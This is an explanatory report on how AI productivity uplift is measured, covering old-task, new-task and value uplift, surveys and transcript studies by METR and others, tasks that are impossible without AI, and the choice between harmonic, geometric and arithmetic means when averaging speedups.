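Uplifts measured on different tasks also can't be multiplied together. An older model might make people 3x as fast at writing a small program and 1.1x as fast at repairing a large one. If a newer model makes people 1.8x as fast as the older one does on small programs, 1.1 × 1.8 isn't the newer model's uplift over no AI on either task.

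Differences between people are harder to notice, because two studies may both describe their participants as experienced programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's early-2025 trial, estimated how much results might vary if someone repeated the trial. If the effect varied between repetitions as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of the results would fall between tasks taking 55% less time with AI and tasks taking 193% more, or speedup factors of about 2.2x to 0.34x. This range depends heavily on the assumption about variation, and trials of programmers may well agree more closely. Still, a factor from one group is weak evidence about another group, and a chain that takes its two factors from different groups has the same weakness.

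The errors in the factors multiply as well. If both are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high.

Multiplying the two METR results doesn't give a valid uplift figure for Fable 5 over no AI, even though 1.22 × 1.8 gives a plausible 2.2x. The 1.22x comes from ten developers choosing work from their own projects with late-2025 tools, and METR thinks it is too low. The 1.8x comes from everyone improving one script, and its baseline is Opus 4.6, a newer model than the ten developers had. No factor connects the late-2025 tools to Opus 4.6, and the two results also come from different tasks and people.

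METR could supply the link by adding a third group that works on the same script without AI. Refusals should be less of a problem than in the late-2025 trial, because participants would give up AI for one paid task rather than half of their own work. The group would need more than eight hours, though, because it would have to work until its script ran as fast as the one people produced with Opus 4.6.

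## Choosing which tasks to count: old tasks, new tasks or value

Even with an agreed baseline, the engineer's uplift depends on which tasks are counted, because she writes more pull requests once AI halves the time they take. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, people in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, most often from taking on new tasks.

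In its note on definitions of uplift, METR separates "old tasks", the ones a person would do in a typical day without AI, from "new tasks", the ones she chooses knowing that AI is available. She may do some of the new tasks by hand. The note defines three measures:

old-task uplift = time for the old tasks without AI / time for the old tasks with AI

new-task uplift = time for the new tasks without AI / time for the new tasks with AI

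value uplift = value of the work done with AI / value of the work done without AI

Old-task and new-task uplift each compare how long one fixed list of tasks takes with and without AI. Value uplift compares the value of a day's work with and without AI, when the person can choose her tasks freely in both cases.

### One day, three answers

Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. METR assumes that with AI she still spends half the day on each kind of work, so she writes four documents and eight pull requests.

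The old list of eight items took eight hours and now takes six, so old-task uplift is 8/6, or 1.33x. The new list of twelve items takes eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so new-task uplift is 12/8, or 1.5x.

Calculating value uplift requires a rule for what a day's work is worth. The note multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root of the result. Under this rule, doubling both doubles the value, and a day with no documents is worth nothing, however much code it produces. The day without AI is worth √(4 × 4), or 4, and the day with AI is worth √(4 × 8), or 5.66, so value uplift is 1.41x.

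| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33x |
| Value (square-root rule) | 4 | 5.66 | 1.41x |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.5x |

These are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1x and 2x, the speedups on documents and pull requests.

The three figures are close because AI only halves the time for one of the two tasks. METR also gives an example where a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. An engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between the two used to write four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now writes four of each. Old-task uplift is 1.67x, value uplift is 2.24x and new-task uplift is 3x. Two authors could therefore agree on how fast the engineer works and still report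 uplifts that differ by nearly a factor of two.

Each measure suits a different use. A manager whose team has fixed duties needs old-task uplift to work out how many hours those duties will take. New-task uplift shows how long this month's output would take to reproduce without AI. An employer who wants to know how much more the engineer now contributes needs value uplift, which is the hardest to measure because somebody has to judge what the work is worth.

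### Why value uplift normally lies in between

METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift is at least as large as old-task uplift and at most as large as new-task uplift.

With AI, she could repeat her old list in six hours instead of eight, so value uplift is at least 8/6. Under the square-root rule, 2.83 documents and 5.66 pull requests are worth as much as four of each, and with AI they take only 5.66 hours. No mix of equal value is faster, so value uplift is 8/5.66, or 1.41x.

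Without AI, she would need twelve hours to reproduce her new list item by item, but she could match its value in 11.3 hours by writing 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests. Value uplift is therefore 11.3/8, which is again 1.41x. Reproducing the full list gives an upper bound of 12/8.

The argument works for other rules too, because the quickest way to reach a given value can't take longer than any other way. Where value uplift falls between the two ends depends on how well one kind of work replaces the other. If every pull request needed exactly one document, the engineer would keep the numbers equal and fit 5.33 of each into her day with AI, and all three measures would be 1.33x.

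Economists know this result from price indices, which measure changes in the cost of living. A simple index compares the price of one fixed basket of goods at two dates. Suppose beef doubles in price and families switch to chicken. A basket from before the change contains a lot of beef, so it overstates the rise in the cost of living for families who can switch. A basket from after the change contains little beef, so it leaves out most of the harm. METR credits the inequalities to a 1924 paper by the economist A. A. Konüs on how fixed-basket indices relate to the true change in the cost of living. For uplift, the tasks are the goods and the hours they take are the prices. Since AI reduces those hours, the old tasks understate the gain and the new tasks overstate it.

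Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the inequality for the case in which doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. Without that condition, "value uplift" can refer to more than one number. Suppose returns diminish, so that the value of the engineer's day is the fourth root of the product of documents and pull requests. Her day with AI is worth only 1.19 times her day without it, which is less than her old-task uplift. The ratio of times needed to reach the same value is still 1.41x, because the new rule ranks possible days in the same order as the old one. A direct ratio of values makes sense for quantities such as profit or the number of papers published. When value is just a general sense of what is worth doing, only the ratio of times has a clear meaning.

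### When the order fails

The inequality also assumes that people choose the tasks that produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each one. There is a reason to doubt this, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents, and changes her day to six documents and four pull requests. This takes eight hours with AI and ten without, so her new-task uplift is 1.25x, below the old-task figure of 1.33x. The value of her day rises by a factor of only 1.22.

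Enjoying AI tools can have a similar effect on value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, suggests that writing code is often more fun than it used to be, which may lead people to spend more time on it. If the engineer writes two documents and twelve pull requests, a count of her code would show a 3x increase and her new-task uplift would be 1.75x, but her value uplift would again be 1.22x.

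METR lists further complications that could reverse the order. People may use a tool that slows them down today because they expect to get better at it. Employers find it hard to give staff incentives that maximize their productivity. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks, so it is easy to apply a speedup to the wrong work.

To illustrate the problem, the note uses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that using Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They used O*NET, a catalogue of occupations and their tasks. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of these tasks, weighted by wages, and the estimated time saving on them was 80%, a 5x speedup. If people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of work, the gain is about 0.11 × ln(5), which gives the 17%.

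Although the catalogue describes old tasks, which should make this method's figure too low, METR thinks the figure is probably too high because the 5x comes from the particular requests people brought to Claude. One catalogue entry covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. A secretary might have spent ten hours a week on this entry, mostly on invoices, and now spend the same ten hours but have Claude draft many more memos. The 5x may be right for the memos, but it is weak evidence about the invoices. If people shift their work far enough within such groups of tasks, they could get a very large speedup on the requests they make and almost no gain in value.

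### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

New-task uplift is most misleading when the new tasks include work that nobody would have done by hand. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks" when the time saved greatly overstates its value.

Suppose the engineer spends one hour of her day using AI to build a dashboard that would take her 40 hours by hand. In the other seven hours she writes four documents and six pull requests. The whole day's work would take 50 hours without AI, so her new-task uplift is 50/8, or 6.25x. But she could have built the dashboard by hand before and never did, so it was not worth 40 hours to her. She gave up two pull requests to build it, so it is presumably worth at least as much as those. If it is worth only slightly more, her value uplift is barely above the 1.41x she would have had without the dashboard.

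Cunningham and Whitfill explain the gap with a demand curve, which shows how many units of a task a person would do depending on how long each one takes. For simplicity, this example assumes that an hour spent on other work is always worth the same to the engineer. She would have written four pull requests without AI, so it saves her 30 minutes on each, or two hours in total. She did not write the four extra ones when they took an hour each, but does now that they take half an hour, so each is worth between 30 and 60 minutes of her time. Subtracting the half hour she spends on each leaves a net gain of between zero and 30 minutes per extra pull request.

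Her total gain is therefore between two and four hours. The old-task calculation gives two hours because it leaves out the gain on the extra pull requests, and the new-task calculation gives four because it counts the full 30 minutes for each of them. For the dashboard, the new-task calculation gives 39 hours, though the real gain could be a few minutes. If a list includes a task that a person could not have done without AI, the new-task calculation has no finite answer.

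Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Earlier tools had not saved enough effort to make this worthwhile. Apps that would have taken months to write by hand now took minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain in productivity. But he had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps were worth little compared with the work they used to require.

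Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest, but they don't measure how common the tasks are. Value can also be hard to predict. Some experiments that take little effort turn out to matter a great deal, and a person who never tried them when they took more may not have known what they were worth.

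Kwa describes barely useful code that METR staff have generated but would not have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. In another case, someone redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa also estimates a minimum value for such code. Most of the staff get a speedup of less than 25x on it, so an hour with AI produces what would take at most 25 hours by hand. If someone chooses that over an hour of writing important code by hand, the result must be worth at least as much as that hour of important code. Each hour the code would have taken by hand is therefore worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour spent writing important code. This minimum assumes that people choose sensibly, which Kwa doubts.

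Redwood Research also wants anyone who converts staff reports into an acceleration figure to account for low-value tasks that people would not otherwise have done.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Most surveys ask how much faster people work and let respondents decide which tasks to consider. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, run from February to April 2026, asked about speed and value separately. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers.

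The speed question asked how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. For value, the survey told people to consider what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and asked three questions:

- How many months would they have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would their team have to hire to replace them?
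- A third question asked about a fraction of the value. METR intended the answer to be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half.

The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The inequality predicts this order if people answered the speed question about their new tasks. An organization that asked only about speed would have reported at least 1.5 times the uplift of one that asked about value.

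METR had expected an even larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends a tenth of her working week on the website and AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work, her speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. Her old-task uplift is 1x, because she didn't build websites before, and her value uplift may be only a little above that.

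Among the value questions, the month and fraction questions should have produced about the same uplift, but their answers differed noticeably. METR had also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because people who split up work lose time coordinating, but the answers were not clearly higher. Respondents differed on which question was most intuitive, but using each person's preferred question gave broadly similar results.

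The survey also repeated one of the value questions for other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the mistaken estimate that developers in METR's first trial gave at about that time. They were different people doing different work, but the similarity suggests that the survey recorded the same kind of belief. If so, the rise to 2x shows that people feel AI helps them more than it did a year earlier, but it doesn't show how much AI helped in either year.

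METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew people tend to overestimate AI's help and lowered their answers towards the truth. Other possible explanations are that they corrected too far, do work that AI helps less with, or have less freedom to move towards tasks with large gains.

METR then examined the seven people who had given 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain because it saw no increase in value that large in their work. It was somewhat suspicious of two others, whose descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspects that this raised the speed or quantity of output more than its value. It had too little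 information to judge the remaining two. Seven people are too few to support a general correction, but METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them.

Very high answers from AI company staff deserve similar caution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated Anthropic staff's answers of up to 12x as very weak evidence, partly because they gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls.

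The survey's sample limits what its medians can show. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. It removed 10 of the original 359 responses because of impossible or contradictory answers. Such checks can detect careless respondents, but not those who consistently misjudge their own productivity.

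As another indication of value, the survey asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence, mainly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. It also had to rely on Claude to estimate the salaries. OpenAI's question about trading away a team's compute or headcount partly avoids the first problem, because researchers weigh the tools against other resources for the same work. Both questions measure value without asking anyone to list tasks. For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's gains with less bias than the employee does.

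### METR's analysis of Claude Code transcripts

Transcripts of work with AI record the new tasks directly, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memory of what they did. METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January 2026, and calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day.

To estimate the time with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several sessions. To estimate the time without AI, METR had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize the transcripts and GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer familiar with the project would need for the successful parts of the work. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work, and time spent setting up the AI itself.

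METR calls the resulting factors of 1.5x to 13x a "soft upper bound" on each person's real productivity gain, partly because the transcripts contain only work done with AI, and people use AI where they expect it to help. If a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends another four hours in meetings, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so uplift over the eight-hour day is 2.5x.

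Low-value tasks raise the factors further. One staff member estimated how long eight of their own pull requests would have taken without AI, and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without it. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time. If they were worth nothing, the person's factor on this work would fall by nearly half, for example from 6x to about 3.2x. They were probably worth something, so a correction for value should be smaller.

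GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI as well. When METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones, GPT-5's were usually longer. On average, they were within a factor of two to three of the human estimates. METR considers this accurate enough to tell gains of 1x, 10x and 100x apart, but it is not accurate enough to show whether someone's factor is 4x or 8x. When METR asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work, every answer was below the estimate from their transcripts.

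The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, but the extra tasks it makes possible may be worth less, and the transcripts don't show the two effects separately. The upper bound is "soft" because someone could gain more from AI outside Claude Code, for example by using a chatbot for writing, although METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

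Randomized trials don't necessarily measure old-task or new-task uplift either. In METR's trials of open-source developers, people listed their tasks knowing that they could use AI on about half of them. METR thinks these lists were plausibly somewhere between old and new tasks. METR (2026) found that many developers in the late-2025 trial held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, so the trial missed some of the work most typical of a new-task list. The later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 gave everyone the same script to improve, so METR's 1.8x figure doesn't include any effect of people choosing different work. If Fable 5 also leads researchers to take on different projects, the pilot doesn't measure whether those projects are worth more.

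## Handling tasks that people could not do without AI

If someone could never have done a task without AI, the time without AI is infinite and so is the speedup factor. More often the time is finite but unknown, and the factor is only as accurate as someone's guess of how long the task would have taken.

Suppose the engineer works a 40-hour week. She spends 39 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and one hour using AI to build an interactive map that would have taken her 400 hours unaided. Without AI, the week's work would take 439 hours, so her new-task uplift is 439/40, or 11x. If the map would have taken 800 hours, the uplift would be 21x, and if it would have taken 100 hours, 3.5x. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate for a task that took her one hour. If uplift is instead measured by value, and the map is worth as much to her as five hours of ordinary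 work, the week is worth 44 ordinary hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.1x.

METR's website example has a milder version of the problem. If the academic's website would have taken 15 times as long by hand instead of 30 times, her speed uplift would be 2.4x instead of 3.9x, even though the rest of her week is the same.

### How common such tasks are

In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people developing a language model of that name reviewed the tasks they had completed with AI. They estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI, with the same scope, quality and other resources. For 151 of 455 tasks (33.2%), they answered that they could not have done it at all. They estimated more than eight hours for another 27.3%, so for about three in five tasks their answers set no upper limit on the time without AI.

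Participants probably interpreted "could not" in different ways. They said they could not have done 40% of coordination tasks without AI, a higher share than for any other kind of task, although people coordinated projects long before AI. Some may have meant that they could not have done the work in the time available. The round percentages for coordination also suggest that it covered as few as ten tasks.

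Anthropic (2025) asked a looser question in an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. The *Claude at Work Survey* defined this as work that no one would have done if Claude hadn't. People chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the 27% is approximate. Many of their examples, such as dashboards and small repairs, were things they could have done by hand but would not have bothered with. But one back-end engineer built a complex user interface and said they could not have done it alone, "definitely not on time", though perhaps someone else at the company could have.

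In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of 331 answers, 45% described familiar work done faster, which did not answer the question. Another 36.9% described work that used to be out of reach or impractical, and 12.4% described work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents. Nobody could direct agents without AI, so there is no time without AI to compare against. Analysts should count the time spent directing agents as part of the time that using AI takes, not as output.

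### The new-goods problem

Economists who measure the cost of living have a similar difficulty with new products. To compare a family's costs in two years, they need prices for both, but a product that wasn't sold in the first year has no price for that year. In 1940 John Hicks proposed using the reservation price for the missing price, meaning the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. Hausman (2002), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI*, calls it the "virtual price".

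The reservation price of a task is the most time a person would spend on it. If a map is worth five ordinary hours to an engineer, she would build it if it took four hours and skip it if it took six. Her reservation price is five hours, whether building the map without AI would take her 400 hours or be impossible.

Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019) explain in *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem* that Hicks's approach assumes people already have preferences about products that don't yet exist. The reservation price is hard to find in practice because nobody has seen buyers face it.

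Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that using the old market price instead can overstate the gain. Suppose someone invents a way to turn lead into gold, and the price of gold falls by 99%. Families spent almost nothing on gold before, so a calculation with their old spending shares finds almost no gain. Once gold is cheap, they buy many things made of it and spend 1% of their income on them. At the old price, that gold would have cost 100 times as much, or their entire income. Adding the 99% they spend on everything else, their new purchases would have cost 1.99 times their income. A calculation with their new spending shares therefore makes them look about twice as rich, even though most of the gold only replaces steel or bronze.

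Cunningham suspects that his own gain from ChatGPT is much smaller than the time it appears to save him. If he spends five minutes a day using it for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, he seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would not otherwise have spent the time on such work.

An infinite reservation price doesn't have to mean an infinite gain. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, work through a case in which buyers would want a little of the new product at any price, however high. The gain is still finite as long as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other products can replace the new one, is above 1. It depends only on that elasticity and on the share of spending that goes to the new product:

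gain as a ratio = 1 / (1 − share)^(1 / (elasticity − 1))

If a new product takes 10% of spending, the gain is about 11% at an elasticity of 2, 5% at 3 and 1% at 10. The map takes one hour of the engineer's 40-hour week, or 2.5%, so at an elasticity of 2 it would raise the value of her week by only 2.6%. The map would be worth the five hours assumed above only if the elasticity were about 1.27, meaning that hardly anything else she could do would make up for not having it.

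The estimated gain also depends on the shape of the demand curve. Diewert and Feenstra think that an infinite reservation price seems high and that this formula may overstate gains. When they applied it to sales of frozen juice in one grocery store, it gave gains about six times as large as a more flexible model did. Hausman proposes a cautious alternative that draws a straight demand line through the observed price and quantity. The gain is then half of the spending on the new product, divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, the engineer's hour on the map brings a gain of at least 15 minutes.

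### Limits on the value of new work

When nobody knows the reservation price, people's choices still put limits on it, as they did for the dashboard. If the engineer freely chose the map over ordinary work, it is worth at least the hour she spent on it. She probably gave up the least useful hour of her week, so this minimum may be less than the value of an average hour. If she could have built the map in 400 hours before AI and chose not to, it is worth less than 400 hours. These limits put the uplift for her week between 1x and 11x, a range too wide to be much use.

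Her other choices can narrow the range. If last year's model would have let her build the map in ten hours and she chose not to, the map is worth less than ten hours of her time, and her uplift is below 1.23x. The same reasoning applies to the personal apps that Cunningham and Whitfill describe. Cursor and Claude Opus 4 did not make the apps worth building, so the apps were worth less than the effort those tools still required. That upper limit is much lower than months of writing code by hand.

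An experiment could narrow the range from both sides. Cunningham suggests making AI-assisted tasks slower, for example by requiring people to solve CAPTCHAs for five minutes, and seeing which tasks they drop. If the engineer still built the map when it took three hours but not when it took six, it would be worth between three and six hours, and her uplift would be between 1.05x and 1.13x. For a task that was impossible until this year, such an experiment may be the only way to find an upper limit on its value, since nobody had the chance to decline it before.

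The lower limit assumes that people choose a task for the value of its result. The limit fails if the engineer builds the map for fun, out of curiosity about what the AI can do or, as METR (2026) points out, to learn something for later work. She may also misjudge the time. If she expected the map to take one hour and it took six, her choice shows only that she thought it was worth at least one hour of her time.

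The upper limit can fail for other reasons. Before AI, she may never have thought of the map, or she may have believed it would take 400 hours when it would have taken 30. The map may also have become more useful since she declined it, perhaps because a customer has started asking for one. And if her manager decided what she worked on, the choices reflect what the manager valued.

### Ways of counting these tasks

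Analysts can get a finite figure for the engineer's week in several ways. The table assumes that someone who already had the skills would need 20 hours for the map, and that the engineer would spend the other 380 of her 400 hours learning those skills.

| Treatment of the map | Hours counted for it | Uplift for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Her own time without AI | 400 | 11x |
| Leave out the map and the hour spent on it | none | 1x |
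| Cap the time at one working week | 40 | 2x |
| Spread the learning over ten similar jobs | 58 | 2.4x |
| Use a skilled professional's time | 20 | 1.5x |
| Use its value in ordinary hours | 5 | 1.1x |

Excluding tasks that people could not do without AI makes the figure too low by whatever those tasks add. The analyst also has to remove the hour spent on the map, since otherwise the worker would seem to have slowed down, doing 39 hours' worth of work in 40 hours. The bias grows as AI improves, because better models make more tasks possible and excluding them omits more of the gain. In the Atria Dawn records, the exclusion would remove a third of the tasks. Official price statistics have had the same bias. According to Hausman, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics took 15 years to include mobile phones in its consumer price index, and he estimates that by 1994 consumers were gaining more than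 $50 billion a year from them.

Capping the time without AI keeps the task in the calculation and stops it from dominating the result. The cap understates the time saved whenever the true time is longer, but it can still overstate the value, as the 40 hours in the table do. The result also depends heavily on the cap. Eight hours would give 1.2x and 100 hours would give 3.5x, so an author who uses a cap should show results for several.

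A time limit in an experiment caps the time it can record for people working without AI. If people finish a task in two hours with AI, and someone without AI stops after eight hours with the task unfinished, the speedup is at least 4x. Statisticians call the eight hours a censored observation, because the true time is longer. Dropping unfinished attempts biases the result further, and METR's late-2025 trial may also have had this problem.

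Counting the time to learn the skill requires a guess about how often the engineer will use it again. If she never makes another map, all 380 hours of learning count toward this one, but if she makes ten in total, only 38 hours count toward each.

Estimating how long someone who already has the skill would need avoids that guess. In a study of 100,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic defined the time without AI as the hours a human professional would need, and had Claude estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organization, had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer, working alone without AI, would need to reproduce each change to the public code of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. Nobody could do that much in a day without AI, but the method still gives a finite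 estimate of how long it would take.

This method overstates the time saved on familiar work and understates it on unfamiliar work. METR notes that people mostly do tasks they specialize in, so they need less time than the average experienced engineer. They would need far longer than a professional for a task outside their field. The method also leaves out the time needed to find and brief the professional, and it measures the cost of producing the result, which can far exceed its value.

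Analysts can also report tasks that are impossible without AI separately, as the Atria Dawn team did by giving them their own column beside the bands of estimated hours. Readers can then see what share of the work has no meaningful speedup factor. But that share does not measure uplift, and counting tasks gives a five-minute job the same weight as a month-long project.

Comparing completion rates avoids the need to estimate how long a task would take without AI. Suppose 20 people try a task with AI and 20 try it without, and each person has eight hours. If 15 people finish with AI and three finish without it, AI has raised the completion rate from 15% to 75%. The difference of 60 percentage points is safer to report than the ratio of 5x, which would become infinite if nobody finished without AI. Both numbers apply only to this time limit, because more of the unaided group might finish if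 they had a month. The comparison also doesn't measure how much time AI saves people who would have finished without it.

In principle, asking about value directly is the best way to handle impossible tasks. METR's question about months of equally valuable work did not require people to imagine doing the same tasks. The engineer can ignore the 400 hours and consider how much ordinary work would be worth as much as her week with the map. Her answer is finite as long as some amount of other work would be worth as much. METR also says that speed questions can miss gains when AI makes more valuable tasks possible.

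The weakness is that people find value harder to judge than speed. If the engineer is excited about her map and puts its value at 50 hours instead of five, her uplift rises from 1.1x to 2.2x. An interviewer could ask her separately for the longest time she would have been willing to spend on the map. If she says 50 hours but didn't build it last year, when it would have taken ten, the interviewer has reason to doubt her answer.

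## Averaging speedups across tasks and people

Taking a simple average of the speedup factors for individual tasks can overstate the overall speedup by more than half. For example, if two tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 20% of the time on one and 80% on the other, they take 48 minutes and 12 minutes with AI. Together they take one hour instead of two, which is a 50% saving and a 2x speedup. But the speedup factors for the two tasks are 1.25x and 5x, which average to 3.1x.

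The plain average is too high because it weights both speedups equally, even though the engineer now spends four times as long on the task with the smaller speedup. The average of 3.1x would be correct if she spent an hour with AI on each kind of work, because she would then finish in two hours what used to take 6.25 hours (1.25 + 5).

### Three kinds of mean

The arithmetic mean is the everyday average, the sum of the numbers divided by how many there are. The geometric mean is the root of the numbers' product, using the square root for two numbers and the cube root for three. The harmonic mean is found by dividing 1 by each number, averaging the results and dividing 1 by that average. For speedups of 1.25x and 5x, the arithmetic mean is 3.1x, the geometric mean 2.5x and the harmonic mean 2x.

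The three means always fall in that order unless all the speedups are equal, and the gaps between them widen as the speedups spread out. For speedups of 1.9x and 2.1x, all three round to 2x. The choice of mean matters when AI speeds up some work a lot and other work hardly at all.

Each mean can also give some numbers more weight than others. If the weights w add up to 1 and the speedup factors are s, then:

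arithmetic mean = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …

harmonic mean = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

For a fixed list of tasks, the true speedup is the total time without AI divided by the total time with AI. Each task's time with AI is its time without AI divided by its speedup factor, so the true speedup is the harmonic mean of the speedup factors, weighted by each task's share of the total time without AI. It is also the arithmetic mean of the factors, weighted by each task's share of the total time with AI.

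Both formulas give the same answer for the same list. John proves this in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* for computers that run a set of test programs. In one of her examples, five programs take 2,000 seconds on an old computer and 1,800 on a new one, an overall speedup of 1.11x. The plain arithmetic mean of the five speedups is 1.81x, because it gives the longest program, which ran slower on the new computer, the same weight as the others. With the right weights, the harmonic and arithmetic means are both 1.11x.

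The three measures of uplift correspond to the three means when people divide their time the same way with and without AI. Old-task uplift is the harmonic mean of the speedups, weighted by the share of time people spend on each task without AI. New-task uplift is the arithmetic mean, weighted by the shares of time with AI. If the engineer spends half her day on each kind of work in both cases, the weights are the same and only the type of mean differs.

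Value uplift is the geometric mean of the speedups under the same condition. If she still spends half her day on documents and half on pull requests, the number she finishes of each is multiplied by its own speedup factor. Under the square-root rule, the value of her day is then multiplied by the square root of the product of the two factors. If she spent three quarters of her time on documents, and the value rule reflected that, the uplift would be 1^0.75 × 2^0.25, or 1.19x. The table shows the means for the running example, for METR's harsher example, in which pull requests become five times faster, and for the two tasks above.

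| Speedups, with half the time on each | Harmonic mean (old-task uplift) | Geometric mean (value uplift) | Arithmetic mean (new-task uplift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x and 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 1x and 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 1.25x and 5x | 2x | 2.5x | 3.1x |

An analyst can check the assumption that time shares stay constant. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that people do 1% more of a task for every 1% fall in the time it takes. If the engineer spends a larger share of her time on pull requests when they get faster, the elasticity is above 1 and the geometric mean understates her gain. At an elasticity of 2, for example, she would spend two thirds of her day on pull requests. Her value uplift would be 1.5x and her new-task uplift 1.67x.

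Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of the effect of Claude on the whole economy uses Hulten's theorem, which, as Cunningham and Whitfill explain, assumes an elasticity of 1. The calculation, 0.11 × ln(5), is the logarithm of a geometric mean in which 11% of work is five times faster and the rest is unchanged. That mean is 1.19x, a gain of 19%. The harmonic mean of the same inputs gives a gain of 10% and the arithmetic mean gives 44%, so the estimate depends on how people are assumed to adjust.

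### The case for and against the geometric mean

Computer engineers have argued for decades about how to average speedups. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on summarizing benchmark results, recommends the geometric mean for results that are ratios to a reference machine. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a teaching text on computer performance, explains that with the arithmetic mean, which computer looks faster can depend on which one is the reference. In its example, computer A comes out 5.05 times as fast as B when A is the reference, and B comes out 5.05 times as fast as A when B is.

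The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose AI cuts one hour-long task to six minutes and stretches another to ten hours. The speedups are 10x and 0.1x, which average 5.05x. Giving up AI would then produce speedups of 0.1x and 10x, which also average 5.05x. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, since it is 1x in both directions.

But 1x is wrong as a statement about time, because the two tasks used to take two hours and now take more than ten. John objects to the geometric mean because the times of separate tasks add up, while a geometric mean only makes sense for quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier. Uplift figures from successive years also multiply. Yearly gains of 1.2x, 1.5x and 2x have a geometric mean of 1.53x, the steady yearly gain that would produce the same total. John's objection does hold for hours spent on a list of tasks, so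 a geometric mean of task speedups is appropriate only for a claim about value or about gains that build on each other.

### Averaging logarithms in a trial

Researchers often use a geometric mean in trials without calling it one. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so comparing average log times with and without AI is the same as comparing geometric means. The regression in METR's early-2025 trial makes this comparison.

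Researchers use logarithms because task times vary widely. A ten-hour task that runs 50% over adds five hours, as much as ten one-hour tasks that each run 50% over. In a plain average, chance overruns on a few long tasks can therefore determine the result. On a logarithmic scale, a 50% overrun counts the same whatever the task's length, which makes the estimate steadier.

The regression's result, converted back from logarithms, is a ratio of geometric mean times. Becker and colleagues also read it as a ratio of ordinary averages, which assumes that AI does not change the unexplained variation in times. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, interprets the model more cautiously, as describing the median time for each task.

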